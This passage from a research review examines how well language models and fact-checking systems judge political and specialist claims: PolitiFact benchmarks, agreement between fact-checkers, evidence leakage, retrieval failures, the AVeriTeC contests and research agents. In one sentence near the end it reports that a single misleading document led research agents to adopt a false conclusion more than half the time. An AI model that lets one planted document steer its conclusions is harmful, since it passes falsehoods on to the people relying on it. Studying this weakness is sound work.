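The scores describe a site's audience, which can differ from the slant of its articles. A left-leaning mix of sources could come from the model, from the search engine, or from a link between accuracy and political leaning among websites. DeVerna and colleagues don't try to determine which. A skew in the citations also doesn't show that the verdicts favoured either party. Showing that would require comparing the errors on Democrats' claims with those on Republicans'. Still, a conservative has some reason to be suspicious when a verdict of "false" comes with links to sites that mostly Democrats share.

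### Five labels, three labels, two labels

If fine distinctions are the problem, accuracy should rise when a system has fewer labels to choose from. Sahitaj and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 models on 17,856 PolitiFact claims from 2007 to January 2024. They left out social media posts, most of which PolitiFact had rated false, and merged "pants on fire" into "false". They scored the models on the five remaining labels, on three, and on two, counting "half true" as true in the two-label version.

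Unlike DeVerna and colleagues, they tried to keep PolitiFact's answer out of the evidence. The models saw the top ten search results for each claim, excluding well-known American fact-checking sites and any snippet containing words such as "PolitiFact" or "debunk". The table shows the accuracy of the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, released in December 2024. "Guessing" means picking labels at random in proportion to how common they are.

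| Labels | Guessing | No evidence | With web evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 21.3% | 35.7% | 40.5% |
| Three | 37.1% | 55.6% | 58.9% |
| Two | 50.1% | 70.7% | 73.4% |

Guessing is easier with fewer labels, but that explains only part of the rise. With web evidence, the model scored 24% of the way from guessing to a perfect score when there were five labels, 35% when there were three, and 47% when there were two. So the model could often identify roughly which side a claim belonged on, but not its exact label.

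The two-label row is less certain than the others because accuracy and micro F1 (the F1 score calculated over all claims together) differ in the published two-label results. They should be equal when every claim has one label and gets one verdict. The difference is small for this model (73.4% and 0.747) but large for the smallest one (50.4% and 0.624).

Evidence that didn't include the verdict helped by only three to five points, far less than PolitiFact's summaries helped the models in the other study. But the searches used one unrefined query per claim and returned only short snippets of each result. Better evidence would probably have helped more, though these two studies don't show how much.

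Sahitaj and colleagues also trained a small classifier, ModernBERT, on different parts of the data. With three labels, it scored 0.375 when given the claim and the setting in which someone made it. Adding the speaker's name and description raised the score to 0.445, and adding web evidence brought a smaller gain, to 0.491. The name is informative because some politicians make more false claims than others, but a checker that relies on it will tend to be wrong when an unreliable speaker is right. The models in both studies received the speaker's identity.

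### Newer models

The closest recent result comes from *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026), which used PolitiFact's verdicts to test an automatic method for rating posts on X. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini (2026) scored how misleading each claim was, from 0 to 1. The average score rose from 0.656 for true claims to 0.763 for mostly true, 0.873 for mostly false and 0.918 for false. So the model could detect degrees of truth, but it rated even the true claims as fairly misleading.

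With a cut-off to turn its scores into verdicts, the classifier correctly labelled 92.3% of the claims on the false side but only 52.2% of those on the true side, for a balanced accuracy of about 72%. Its plain accuracy was about 89%, but 91% of the claims were on the false side, so labelling every claim misleading would have scored higher. The full-sized GPT-5.4 separated true claims from false ones somewhat better.

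The test also had no half-true claims, which are likely to give models the most trouble. There is some evidence that models avoid the middle of a scale. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports that models acting as judges under-use verdicts that favor neither side, even when their instructions allow them.

None of this evidence comes from repeating the six-rating test on a model from late 2026. The GPT-5.4 result suggests that some of the difficulty probably remains, but a small model with a single cut-off isn't a good guide to what the best current systems can do with search and time to reason.

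### Counting near misses

In the studies by DeVerna and Sahitaj, a model gets no credit for a rating that is close to the correct one. Rating a true claim "mostly true" lowers the model's score as much as rating it "pants on fire", although the first mistake would hardly mislead anyone.

One alternative is to count verdicts within one step of the reference label as correct. Suppose a system judges 100 claims on the six-level scale, and 35 verdicts are exactly right, 40 are one step off and 25 are further away. Its exact accuracy is 35%, but its within-one-step accuracy is (35 + 40) / 100, or 75%.

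Guessing also scores better on the more generous measure. On the 6,137 claims that DeVerna and colleagues used, a program that always answered "mostly false" would be exactly right 15% of the time and within one step 61% of the time, because the neighbouring ratings are "half true" and "false", and "false" is the most common rating. Against that baseline, 75% is less impressive. *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* (2026) uses a more even sample of 1,165 PolitiFact claims, with about 200 for each rating. On that sample, always answering "mostly false" would be within one step about half the time.

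Within-one-step accuracy also doesn't measure how bad the remaining errors are. If the 25 worst verdicts are all two steps off, the average error is 0.9 steps. If they are all four steps off, it is 1.4 steps, and some true claims have been rated false. The average error reflects this difference, but calculating it means treating the ratings as equally spaced numbers. *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking* codes them from 0 to 5, which makes the step from "pants on fire" to "false" as large as the step from "half true" to "mostly true". The first step is about ridicule and the second about accuracy, so it seems better to merge the bottom two ratings before measuring distance, as Sahitaj and colleagues did before scoring their models.

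Reducing the scale to true and false avoids the question of spacing, but researchers must then decide where to divide it. Sahitaj and colleagues counted "half true" as true, which made 53% of their claims true. Counting it as false would have lowered that share to 33%. A reader comparing two accuracy figures for PolitiFact claims should first check how each study classified the half-true claims.

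### Do fact-checkers agree with one another?

All these scores treat PolitiFact's rating as the right answer. Poynter (2017), the journalism institute that now runs PolitiFact, describes the rating method as editorial, not scientific. A reasonable test of such a method is whether another fact-checker independently reaches the same rating.

*Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker on statements by candidates in the 2016 presidential election. Both had checked only about one statement in ten. According to an appendix by Lee and colleagues, two raters found 77 matching claims among 1,178 PolitiFact articles and 325 from the *Post*. The fact-checkers agreed fairly well on outright truths and falsehoods, but much less often on statements in the range of "half true" and "mostly false".

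In an earlier draft of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), Lim reported overall agreement of 0.52 on Cohen's kappa, which has the same scale as Fleiss's. Lim considered this well below the usual standard in social science. PolitiFact's editor objected to how Lim had matched the two outlets' rating scales. The objection is fair because the *Post* awards up to four Pinocchios and PolitiFact has six ratings, so any conversion will create some disagreements and hide others.

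Lee and colleagues reached a much more reassuring conclusion. They used software to match articles from Snopes and PolitiFact published between January 2016 and August 2022, and found 749 matching claims. The ratings were identical for 521 of them (69.6%). The researchers then read through the 228 disagreements:

| Reason for the different ratings | Claims |
|---|---|
| Snopes has extra categories, such as "satire" or "miscaptioned" | 98 |
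| The two focused on different aspects of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 |
| Snopes found the claim unproven, and PolitiFact called it false | 13 |
| Real contradiction | 1 |

The two organisations contradicted each other only on the Carson claim, so Lee and colleagues see high agreement between them. That seems right for judging a news organisation's honesty, but the other disagreements also matter when scoring a model. For example, both sites found that members of Congress had not received a 21% pay rise. Snopes rated the claim false, while PolitiFact rated it mostly false because lawmakers' office budgets had gone up. A model that gave Snopes's answer would be marked wrong on PolitiFact's scale.

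Snopes and PolitiFact gave identical ratings in 521 of 594 cases, or 88%, after excluding pairs that weren't about the same claim and those where Snopes used a category PolitiFact lacks. This figure may be too high, because Lee and colleagues matched the claims with software and checked by hand only the pairs with different ratings. When they tried the software on Lim's data, about a quarter of the pairs it matched were wrong, so some of the 521 agreements may be between different claims that both happened to be false.

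Fact-checkers often agree by chance because they publish so few positive verdicts. *Fact-check?* (2026) calculates that only 8% of the verdicts in *FACTors* (2025), a dataset of English-language fact-checks from 39 organisations, were "true", or 11% with "mostly true". If two checkers labelled claims at random, each calling 90% false and 10% true, they would agree 82% of the time. *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) reports that Twitter replies citing professional fact-checks of the same post agreed 97.9% of the time on whether it was misleading. Some of that agreement may be due to chance, and some of the replies may have cited the same article.

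Markowitz and colleagues provide the best evidence of where fact-checkers disagree. They searched the *Post*'s database of Trump's false and misleading claims for 513 statements he made as president that PolitiFact had rated half true or worse, and found 77.4% of them. For the 109 statements that both had rated, the correlation between the ratings was only 0.45. Agreement was nearly perfect on "pants on fire" claims and got steadily worse towards "half true", where the number of Pinocchios looked almost random. Still, few ratings differed by more than one category.

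Markowitz and colleagues conclude that the fact-checkers differ in degree and not in kind. The evidence that they don't differ in kind is weaker, because the *Post*'s database contains only statements it considered false or misleading. PolitiFact had rated another 64 statements true or mostly true, and the researchers found only one of these in the database. But they searched by exact wording, so they could have missed others.

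### An older argument about method

Political scientists were debating how to check nuanced claims before language models could do it. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013), Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler objected that fact-checkers treat a statement containing several facts as a single fact, and rate predictions that nobody can yet verify. They argued that these habits rest on an assumption that political facts are unambiguous, which leaves no room for honest disagreement about them.

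The communication researcher Michelle Amazeen replied in 2015 that they had generalised too hastily and that fact-checkers' verdicts are consistent. Amazeen's evidence came from political advertisements in the 2008 and 2012 presidential elections, and she treated all degrees of inaccuracy as the same, so "mostly false" and "false" counted as agreement. In the same year, Marietta and colleagues compared three fact-checkers on more contested subjects. According to Lee and colleagues, the comparison showed that the fact-checkers agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the consequences of the national debt.

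The two sides were partly measuring different things. Amazeen's results support using fact-checkers' verdicts as reference labels when the only question is whether a claim contains something inaccurate. Uscinski and Butler's objections apply most strongly to claims with several parts or an uncertain cause. Later comparisons partly support these objections, because ratings in the middle of the scale are much less reproducible. Agreement between fact-checkers does not prove that they are accurate, because they read each other's work. For example, Snopes rated as unproven a claim that the rapper DMX had been vaccinated against Covid-19 days before a heart attack. Three days later, PolitiFact rated the same claim false in an article that cited Snopes.

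### What unreliable labels do to a score

Errors in the reference labels make a good system look worse than it is. Take a test with only two labels, true and false. Let *a* be the share of claims the system gets right and *p* the share of reference labels that are right, and assume that the two kinds of error are independent. The system's verdict matches the label when both are right, and also when both are wrong, because there is only one wrong answer to give:

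measured accuracy = *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)

If the system is right 95% of the time and the labels are right 85% of the time, the system's measured accuracy is 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.05, or 81.5%. A perfect system would score 85%. Wrong labels therefore also make the differences between systems look smaller, and here a real gap of five points shrinks to 3.5.

Measured accuracy can fall on nuanced claims even if the system judges them as well as simple ones, because the labels used to score it are less reliable. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time on every kind of claim, but the labels are right 98% of the time for simple claims and 75% of the time for nuanced ones. Its measured accuracy would be 93% on simple claims and 73% on nuanced ones.

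Those last two label accuracies are invented, and real ones are hard to find. The audits of SimpleQA and AVeriTeC described earlier found ambiguous questions and disputed verdicts, but their figures don't directly give a value for *p*, because a disagreement doesn't show who was wrong and some half-truths may have no single right rating.

However, the closed-book models disagreed with PolitiFact too often for label errors to explain the results. Snopes gave the same rating as PolitiFact about 70% of the time before any adjustment, while o1, the best closed-book model, did so 42% of the time, though the two comparisons used different claims and scales. With the summaries, GPT-4o matched PolitiFact 86% of the time. It had probably seen PolitiFact's answers, since it agreed with PolitiFact more often than Snopes did.

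The formula also assumes that the system's errors are independent of errors in the labels, which is doubtful. A claim that confuses a fact-checker may confuse a model too, and a model that learned from PolitiFact's articles may repeat PolitiFact's mistakes. In the first example, the system's measured accuracy would be 90% instead of 81.5% if all its errors matched errors in the labels, and 80% if none did.

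## Where do errors arise when the evidence has to be searched for?

Fact-checkers had already published verdicts on many of the claims in the previous two sections, so a system with web access could sometimes look up the answer. For a new claim, the system has to find the evidence itself. A wrong verdict may then come from failing to find the evidence or from misreading it. These errors need different fixes, but an accuracy score doesn't separate them.

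How hard the search is depends on where the evidence lies.

| Where the evidence lies | Example claim | What a checker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| In a published fact-check | Google Earth found an SOS from a woman stranded on a desert island | Find the article that calls the story a hoax |
| Scattered over public pages | The US has reduced its greenhouse emissions in previous years | Combine figures for several years, which show a fall from 2007 to 2017 and a rise in 2018 |
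| In records or people that someone must consult directly | 90% of rural women in Morocco are illiterate | Trace the figure to the speaker's source, a decade-old document from the US aid agency |
| Nowhere yet | Half a million sharks could be killed to make the Covid-19 vaccine | Work out why anyone believes this, and check the reason |

The emissions claim comes from *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an overview of a contest for fact-checking systems. The other claims come from *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022), where NLP stands for natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. Once one organisation has published a check of a claim, that claim moves to the top row for everyone else.

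Official statistics can't settle the Morocco claim because no comparable ones exist. A search for literacy rates won't show where the speaker found the figure, so the surest way to trace it is to ask the speaker. Professional fact-checkers often consult people. Annotators recorded how the original fact-checkers had worked on the 1,215 claims that Schlichtkrull and colleagues added to AVeriTeC in 2024. The fact-checkers used written evidence for 82.4% of the claims, consulted experts for 37.6% and cited another fact-checker for 10.0%, often combining methods.

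A system that only reads web pages can't phone a statistician or request a record that isn't online. This may limit it less than one would expect from the 37.6% figure. In the sample that Glockner and colleagues studied, fact-checkers relied entirely on experts' statements for only one claim in 75. More often, experts helped them find and interpret other evidence, which a system would have to do without that help.

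### Refuting a claim that nothing contradicts

Glockner and colleagues read PolitiFact and Snopes articles about 100 false or mostly false claims. They set aside 25 claims that involved problems such as doctored images or scam websites and classified how the fact-checkers had refuted the other 75.

The fact-checkers refuted only 20 claims (27%) with direct counter-evidence, meaning evidence that rules out a claim regardless of the reason for making it. For example, an interview transcript shows that Ron DeSantis was asked about the coronavirus, which refutes the claim that he never was. For 49 claims (65%), the fact-checkers identified the source the claim was based on and showed that it didn't support the claim or wasn't credible. They rejected five more because no trusted evidence supported them, and the remaining verdict was the one that relied on experts.

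The shark claim, which belongs to the 65%, assumes that Covid-19 vaccines use squalene, a substance harvested from sharks. Until someone claimed that vaccine production would kill sharks, nobody would have published a statement that it would not. The fact-checkers had to identify the assumption and show that it was false.

Software that searches for documents resembling the claim has trouble finding the source that was misread, because an article about squalene neither mentions the claim nor contradicts it. Glockner and colleagues describe the problem as circular, since a system can identify a document as the misread source of a claim only if it already treats the claim as doubtful. Journalists avoid this problem by asking "How do you know that?" and by tracing a claim back across platforms to where it started.

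Glockner and colleagues concluded that the automated methods of 2022 could not refute most real misinformation. Those methods searched mainly with the text of the claim, and later ones are less limited. For example, HerO 2's imaginary fact-checking articles may help, because a model that writes a plausible check of the shark claim will probably mention squalene. The proportions also come from a small sample of claims on two American sites. But the distinction still matters when interpreting test results, because a dataset in which every false claim has direct counter-evidence leaves out most of what fact-checkers do.

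### How published fact-checks leak into the evidence

Datasets of real claims have the opposite problem, because the evidence may include the answer. Glockner and colleagues examined MultiFC, which pairs claims from 26 fact-checking organisations with web search results. They searched automatically for results that came from fact-checking sites or contained telltale phrases, and found leaked evidence for 11,267 of 16,244 false or misleading claims (69.7%). They then read the evidence for 100 of the remaining claims and found leaks in 32. These figures suggest that over three quarters of the false or misleading claims had leaked evidence.

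Blocking fact-checking sites doesn't keep their findings out of the search results, because other sites repeat them. One result that got through was a Pinterest page describing a story about the singer Merle Haggard's estate as fake news. Only 15 of the 100 claims examined had any refuting evidence that didn't derive from a fact-check.

They then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict PolitiFact's ratings from the search results. It was right 59% of the time on claims with leaked evidence and 26% of the time on the others. A current model would do better on both groups, but the gap shows how much a leak can raise a system's measured accuracy. The summaries of PolitiFact articles in the previous section were a deliberate leak of the same kind.

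The AVeriTeC contest had a leak too. Schlichtkrull and colleagues found that the 2024 document collection included human-written fact-checks of some of the newer test claims, and they released a cleaned collection for later research.

### Following the evidence to the verdict

In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) built a checker that records what happens to the evidence at each step. It searches a collection and selects at most eight passages. A language model, called the judge, reads them and gives a verdict. Fixed rules then test whether the judge's reply is consistent, and change the verdict to "not enough information" if it isn't.

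The researchers used 293 claims: 100 from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0 and 100 from AVeriTeC. The FEVER 2.0 claims were written by people trying to fool fact-checking systems. To judge the claims, the researchers used the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, a small model by current standards (parameters are the numbers a model learns in training). They checked every claim under two conditions.

In one condition, the system searched only evidence that annotators had picked out: 46 passages for FEVER, 52 for FEVER 2.0 and, for each AVeriTeC claim, the annotators' own questions and answers. Almost any search of these tiny collections would succeed, so most of the remaining errors had to come from later steps. In the other condition, the system searched 20.8 million Wikipedia passages or, for AVeriTeC, about 73,000 archived web documents.

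With the small collections, a single search found all the reference evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had reference evidence. Accuracy was still 81.0% on FEVER, 74.2% on FEVER 2.0 and 65.0% on AVeriTeC. Labeling every AVeriTeC claim as refuted would have given 66% accuracy, but a balanced accuracy of 25%, compared with the 57.6% achieved.

In many of these errors, the system answered "not enough information" for a claim that the annotators had labelled supported or refuted. This happened with 34 claims, and the judge had the complete evidence for 33 of them. The judge did not reach a verdict on 15 of those 33, and the rules overturned its verdict on the other 18.

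One of the 18 was a FEVER claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring the contributions workers have made to the country's prosperity. The search found the right sentence, which says that the holiday honours those contributions. In its written reasoning, the judge concluded that the claim was refuted, and it marked the sentence as refuting it. But it entered "supported" as the final verdict. One of the rules requires a "supported" verdict to have at least one supporting passage, and this one had none, so the program changed it to "not enough information".

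The rule correctly flagged the verdict but could only withdraw it, even though the reply contained enough information to correct it. In all five such cases, a program that derived the verdict from the judge's marks on the passages would have got the right answer.

Another rule did more damage. When a claim contained a reporting verb such as "said" or "declared", a second call to the model checked whether the evidence showed who had said what. The program detected these verbs crudely and treated "35% of revenue goes to states", a claim about Nigeria, as a report because "states" can be a verb. This check blocked ten verdicts, seven of which were correct. Together, the rules lowered accuracy on AVeriTeC from 71% to 65%. A better list of verbs would presumably recover some of the lost accuracy, so the result is evidence about this design, not about checking verdicts in general.

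The 15 cases in which the judge declined are harder to call errors. In one, the judge did not treat evidence that *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* is science fiction as refuting a claim that it was a horror film. A film can be both, and FEVER's annotators were told to apply the same reasoning to Shakira's citizenship. In four others, the evidence showed that the claim came from a satirical or fabricated news site, and the judge's stated reason for declining was that this was not evidence about the event itself. Human fact-checkers regularly refute claims for this reason, as in the shark example and others like it. A developer could probably fix these cases by telling the model which inferences are allowed.

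### Searching the full collections

Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points when the same system had to search the full collections. Pavlíček and colleagues then tried more elaborate search methods.

| Collection | Search method | Model calls per claim | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | One search | about 1 | 81.0% | 74.2% | 65.0% |
| Full | One search | about 1 | 62.0% | 57.0% | 36.0% |
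| Full | Searches again if the model thinks something is missing | 2 to 3 | 65.0% | 55.9% | 34.0% |
| Full | Plans several questions and follows them up | about 5 | 63.0% | 57.0% | 37.0% |
| Full | Agent chooses its own searches | 8 to 11 | 66.0% | 51.6% | 42.0% |

None of them recovered more than a small part of the loss, and most differences between them are too small to interpret. When the researchers repeated the single search, 32 of the 293 verdicts changed and accuracy moved by two to five points. In a more tightly controlled rerun, searching again when something seemed missing gained one to four points. The agent's six-point lead on AVeriTeC could be real, but its 95% interval runs from −3 to +15. On 714 further Wikipedia claims, the agent was right 54.2% of the time and the single search 55.7%.

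The records show where the reference evidence was lost when the single search led to a wrong verdict. The table covers only claims that have reference evidence.

| What happened to the evidence | Errors, small collections | Errors, full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Not all in the collection | 0 | 37 |
| In the collection, but the search missed some of it | 0 | 28 |
| Found, but dropped before judging | 2 | 3 |
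| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |
| Reached the judge, but the verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

With the full collections, most of these errors occurred on claims with missing evidence. All 37 errors in the top row involve AVeriTeC claims for which the archive lacked at least one web page that the annotators had cited, so no search method could have found every cited page. The missing evidence didn't necessarily cause the errors, since another page may have held the same information.

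The small and full AVeriTeC collections also differ in the kind of text they hold, not just in size. The small ones held answers written by annotators who could see the verdict, whereas the full ones held raw page text. Some of the 29-point fall may therefore come from losing the annotators' summaries of the evidence. Even for the 39 claims whose cited pages were all in the archive, accuracy fell from 67% to 33%. The single search returned every cited page for only six of those claims.

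On Wikipedia, almost the entire drop came from claims labelled "not enough information". The system got 49 of these 65 claims right with the small collections and 14 with the full collections. For 39 of the 65, the small collections contained nothing about the subject, which made "not enough information" an easy answer. A search of all of Wikipedia nearly always finds something related, and the judge then tended to rule the claim supported or refuted. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether evidence the annotators had overlooked justified any of those verdicts.

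### Would a stronger model do better?

Pavlíček and colleagues gave identical passages to ten judges from eight model families, the largest with 122 billion parameters. Every judge declined to give a verdict on some claims that the annotators had decided, from 17 to 82 out of 215. The 9-billion-parameter model declined least often, at 17 times, while the 27- and 122-billion-parameter models from the same family declined 37 and 28 times. Eight of the ten judges produced contradictions like the one in the Labor Day case. Greater size alone didn't remove these faults, at least within this range. But the researchers didn't verify that the passages in this test contained all the evidence, so some of the caution may have been justified.

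The search methods were tested only with the 9-billion-parameter model, which was poor at investigating claims. With the small collections, about half of the agent's investigations of Wikipedia claims ended because it repeated an earlier action. A stronger model would probably plan better searches, so the finding that elaborate search doesn't help is the least likely to carry over. Missing pages would hamper any model, unless it had learned the answer in training or could search the live web.

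The 36% accuracy on AVeriTeC also reflects the design of the system, which cut Wikipedia into two-sentence passages, used short passages for AVeriTeC too, and gave the judge at most 16,000 characters. When Yoon and colleagues compared search methods for HerO 2, retrieving ten whole documents gave an evidence score of 0.522, against 0.404 for ten two-sentence passages. The system that won the 2025 AVeriTeC contest gives its model up to 60,000 characters, and it was right on 60.6% of AVeriTeC claims in a separate test by Usmanova and colleagues. That test used different claims and a different set-up, but the gap is large enough to suggest that longer extracts would recover some of the lost accuracy.

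### Verdicts that count only with evidence

The AVeriTeC contests credit a correct verdict only if the system also found adequate evidence. In 2024, each system could submit up to ten question-and-answer pairs per claim for scoring. The scoring program matched them one to one with the annotators' pairs so as to make the total similarity as high as possible, and then averaged:

evidence score = total similarity of the matched pairs / number of annotators' pairs

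The verdict counted if this score was at least 0.25. Suppose the annotators had three pairs, and the best matches had similarities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0. The evidence score would be 0.8 / 3, or about 0.27, so the verdict would count even though the system had missed one of the pairs completely.

The similarity scores depended on shared wording. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues had people rate 278 pieces of submitted evidence, the ratings had almost no correlation with the scores. One submission scored well because its wording was similar to the annotators' evidence, although its numbers contradicted theirs. For 2025, the organisers switched to a language model that breaks the annotators' evidence into single facts and measures how many of them the submission covers.

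| Contest | Test claims | Restrictions | Winner | Baseline | Winner on "not enough evidence" | Winner on "conflicting evidence" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC 2024 | about 2,200 | none on models | 63% | 11% | 12% | 19% |
| AVeriTeC 2025 | 1,000 | open models, one graphics card, one minute per claim | 33% | 20% | no system above 10% | no system above 10% |
| AVerImaTeC 2026 (images and text) | 352 | none on models | 55% | 11% | 0% | 29% |

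The 2024 winner, InFact, used GPT-4o. Putta and colleagues report that InFact's verdicts on the 500 development claims were 72.4% accurate, compared with 75.2% for HerO, the predecessor of HerO 2. In the contest, which also took evidence into account, InFact beat HerO by 63% to 57%. Although the claims were different, the reversal suggests that the system with the most accurate verdicts isn't always the best at supporting them with evidence.

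Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025), in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, give the 2025 winner's score as 33.17%. The winning team, from the Czech Technical University, had scored 50% in 2024, but the claims, the permitted models and the scoring had all changed, so the drop doesn't mean that systems got worse. According to Ullrich and Drchal (2025), in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8*, the team's 2025 system would have scored 41% under the old evidence test, so the new test accounts for roughly half of the drop. The use of a smaller model in 2025 probably accounts for little of it. When Ullrich and Drchal put GPT-4o into the same system, it scored 40% on the development claims, against 42% with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model they had entered.

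The winner also depended on the scoring method. The organisers' baseline tied for last place with 20% under the new test, but would have come first with 50% under the old one.

The winner took 54 seconds per claim. HerO 2, which came second with 27%, took 29 seconds, and the fastest system took 7 seconds and scored 20%. More time didn't reliably improve accuracy, though. The winner spent part of its 54 seconds writing out its reasoning, and turning this off lowered its development score by only one point.

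### Claims with images

The 2026 contest used claims that paired text with one or more images. Checking many of them means finding out where a picture came from, and fact-checkers had used reverse image search on 67% of the test claims. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes six entries. The winner, from the team behind HerO 2, used Gemini 2.5 Pro and finished only about three claims ahead of a system built on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. A system using GPT-5.1 came third with 35%.

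The third system also had a much lower evidence score than the top two, so the strength of the model wasn't all that mattered. Some search failures arise before the search begins, when the documents are collected. Many pages in the organisers' collection were empty or contained little more than menus and cookie notices. The winning team downloaded them again with an automated browser and gained 24% more text about the claims, which may explain some of its advantage. The text-only contest had a similar problem in 2024, when one team found that at least one of the annotators' documents was badly extracted for 297 of the 500 development claims.

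The winner scored higher on the 22 claims that postdated its model's training data than on the 330 older ones (73% against 53%). This is some evidence that it wasn't relying on remembered fact-checks, although 22 claims is a small sample. The evidence scores are less trustworthy. Cao and colleagues found that two human raters' judgments of how well a submission covered the reference evidence correlated moderately (about 0.5). The automatic score's correlation with the human ratings was only about 0.3, and almost zero for the winner's submissions. Many raters thought the winner's text-only evidence was sufficient where the annotators had included images.

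### The labels that systems miss

Systems in all three contests did very badly on the labels "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence". In 2024, the average score on each label was 6%. For 2025, Pavlíček and colleagues report that no system exceeded 10% on either. The 2026 winner got none of the roughly 21 "not enough evidence" claims right, while the weak baseline got about four. The winner scored 29% on "conflicting evidence", which is two claims out of seven.

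Contestants have little reason to work on predicting AVeriTeC's two rare labels, "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence/cherrypicking". About two thirds of the newer claims are refuted and only 16% have one of the rare labels, so a system that never uses those labels loses little. One 2024 team blocked its system from using them because its model chose them too often.

The evidence requirement may also penalize systems unfairly on these claims, since it's unclear what they should submit to show that evidence is lacking. But the scoring can't be the whole explanation, because the systems called the claim refuted in 60% of the cases where human raters in 2024 read the evidence they had found and considered it insufficient.

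These systems give verdicts too readily, whereas the judge in the small collections declined too readily. The difference probably depends more on instructions, incentives and the amount of related text than on any stable ability to recognise when evidence is sufficient. The same 9-billion-parameter model went from declining too readily to giving verdicts too readily when the collection grew. Setting a threshold for declining, which a later section covers, can't fully make up for a model that misjudges how much its evidence proves.

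### The same system on other datasets

In August 2026, Usmanova and colleagues tested nine methods on AVeriTeC and three other datasets. SciFact has claims about biomedical research, ClimateFEVER pairs climate claims with Wikipedia, and ClimateCheck pairs social media posts about the climate with 394,269 scientific abstracts.

No system was best on all four. SANCTUARY, another entrant in the 2025 contest, had a macro F1 of 0.70 on SciFact and 0.31 on ClimateCheck. On AVeriTeC, it gave the right verdict more often than the 2025 winner (70.9% against 60.6%). But when correct verdicts counted only if they also had matching evidence under the 2024 rule, it scored far lower than the winner (22.0% against 53.6%).

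Retrieved evidence sometimes made verdicts less accurate. Researchers gave two Llama 3.1 models from 2024 the same claims with and without search results. On AVeriTeC, the results raised accuracy by 21.6 points for the smaller model and 6.8 for the larger, but on ClimateCheck they lowered it by 24.4 and 19.4 points, respectively. ClimateCheck's posts use slang and hashtags and share few words with the abstracts being searched, so a search based on matching words returned poor evidence, and the models apparently relied on it. A leading commercial model also did worse with retrieved evidence than with the claim alone.

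A simple classifier that was given only the words of the claim got 60.2% on ClimateCheck, more than either Llama model with or without evidence. A claim's wording shouldn't reveal whether it is true, so this result reflects the dataset as much as the models. Some labels are also doubtful. Two AI models reviewed 40 errors across the four datasets and attributed 38% of them to wrong or debatable labels, so Usmanova and colleagues advise against reading much into gaps of less than about five points.

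Replacing the search results with the annotators' evidence raised the Llama models' accuracy by 14 to 22 points, depending on the dataset. Usmanova and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck. The gain is similar in size to the loss that Pavlíček and colleagues measured when they replaced the annotators' evidence with search results. On AVeriTeC, the comparison has the same weakness as theirs, because the annotators' answers are easier to use than the pages they came from. Letting an agent search again gave higher accuracy on AVeriTeC claims than a single search, but far lower accuracy than the annotators' evidence did.

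## Can research agents verify claims that take an expert hours?

Specialist claims can be hard to check even when all the evidence is public, because it may be spread over several papers and the verdict may depend on a qualification deep inside one of them. Research agents are language models that plan their own searches, read what they find and search again. In a test published in March 2026, the best of them agreed with expert-reviewed labels on 83% to 87% of specialist claims, although agents had helped to revise those labels. In a July 2026 study, a single misleading document made similar agents adopt a false conclusion more than half the time.

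The claims in these studies come from *deep research reports*, which are long, referenced answers that research agents write to a question. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) found in *DeepFact* that a single report can contain hundreds of checkable claims, and that a hard claim can take hours to settle. In their pilot, people who specialised in one branch of language-model research were slower and made more mistakes when checking a report about a neighbouring branch.

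### What the source says and what is true

Such a report can be checked for citation support, meaning whether each reference supports the sentence that cites it, but this doesn't establish whether the sentence is true.

The agent that Huang and colleagues built accepted a false claim that was supported by its citation. The claim, from one report, was that some researchers propose training special models to grade long texts. The paper it cited says that an earlier study proposed such a model, but that study had only used existing language models as graders.

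A source can also go out of date. SciFact, the dataset of biomedical claims mentioned in the previous section, includes a claim that ADHD medication does not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. The abstract supplied with the claim supports it, but later studies with longer follow-up found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. (Even that may not refute the claim, because the later studies covered a wider range of conditions, including high blood pressure.)

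Conversely, a bad citation doesn't make a claim false. Another report stated that 75% of US participants in a 2024 trial called PILLAR preferred an injection for preventing HIV to daily pills. The press release it cited mentions neither the trial nor the figure, and the trial hadn't finished. Other studies have found similar preferences, so a looser claim that most participants in such studies prefer the injection could be true even though the press release doesn't support it.

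Citation checks also skip every sentence without a reference, and in these reports such sentences often combine several sources. To judge whether a claim is true, a checker has to search beyond the report's own references.

Some claims can only be tested by repeating the work, so even a wide search can't settle them. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that automate scientific research and found that only 38% had released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run.

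### How often specialists are right

Huang and colleagues recruited PhD students in five fields, including public health and control theory, who had all published in their area. Each student wrote six research questions, and three deep research systems wrote reports answering them. Each student then chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. This gave 15 reports in total, which implies that there were only five students. The researchers sampled about 40 claims per report, favouring those that mattered most to its argument and those that an automatic checker had marked as doubtful.

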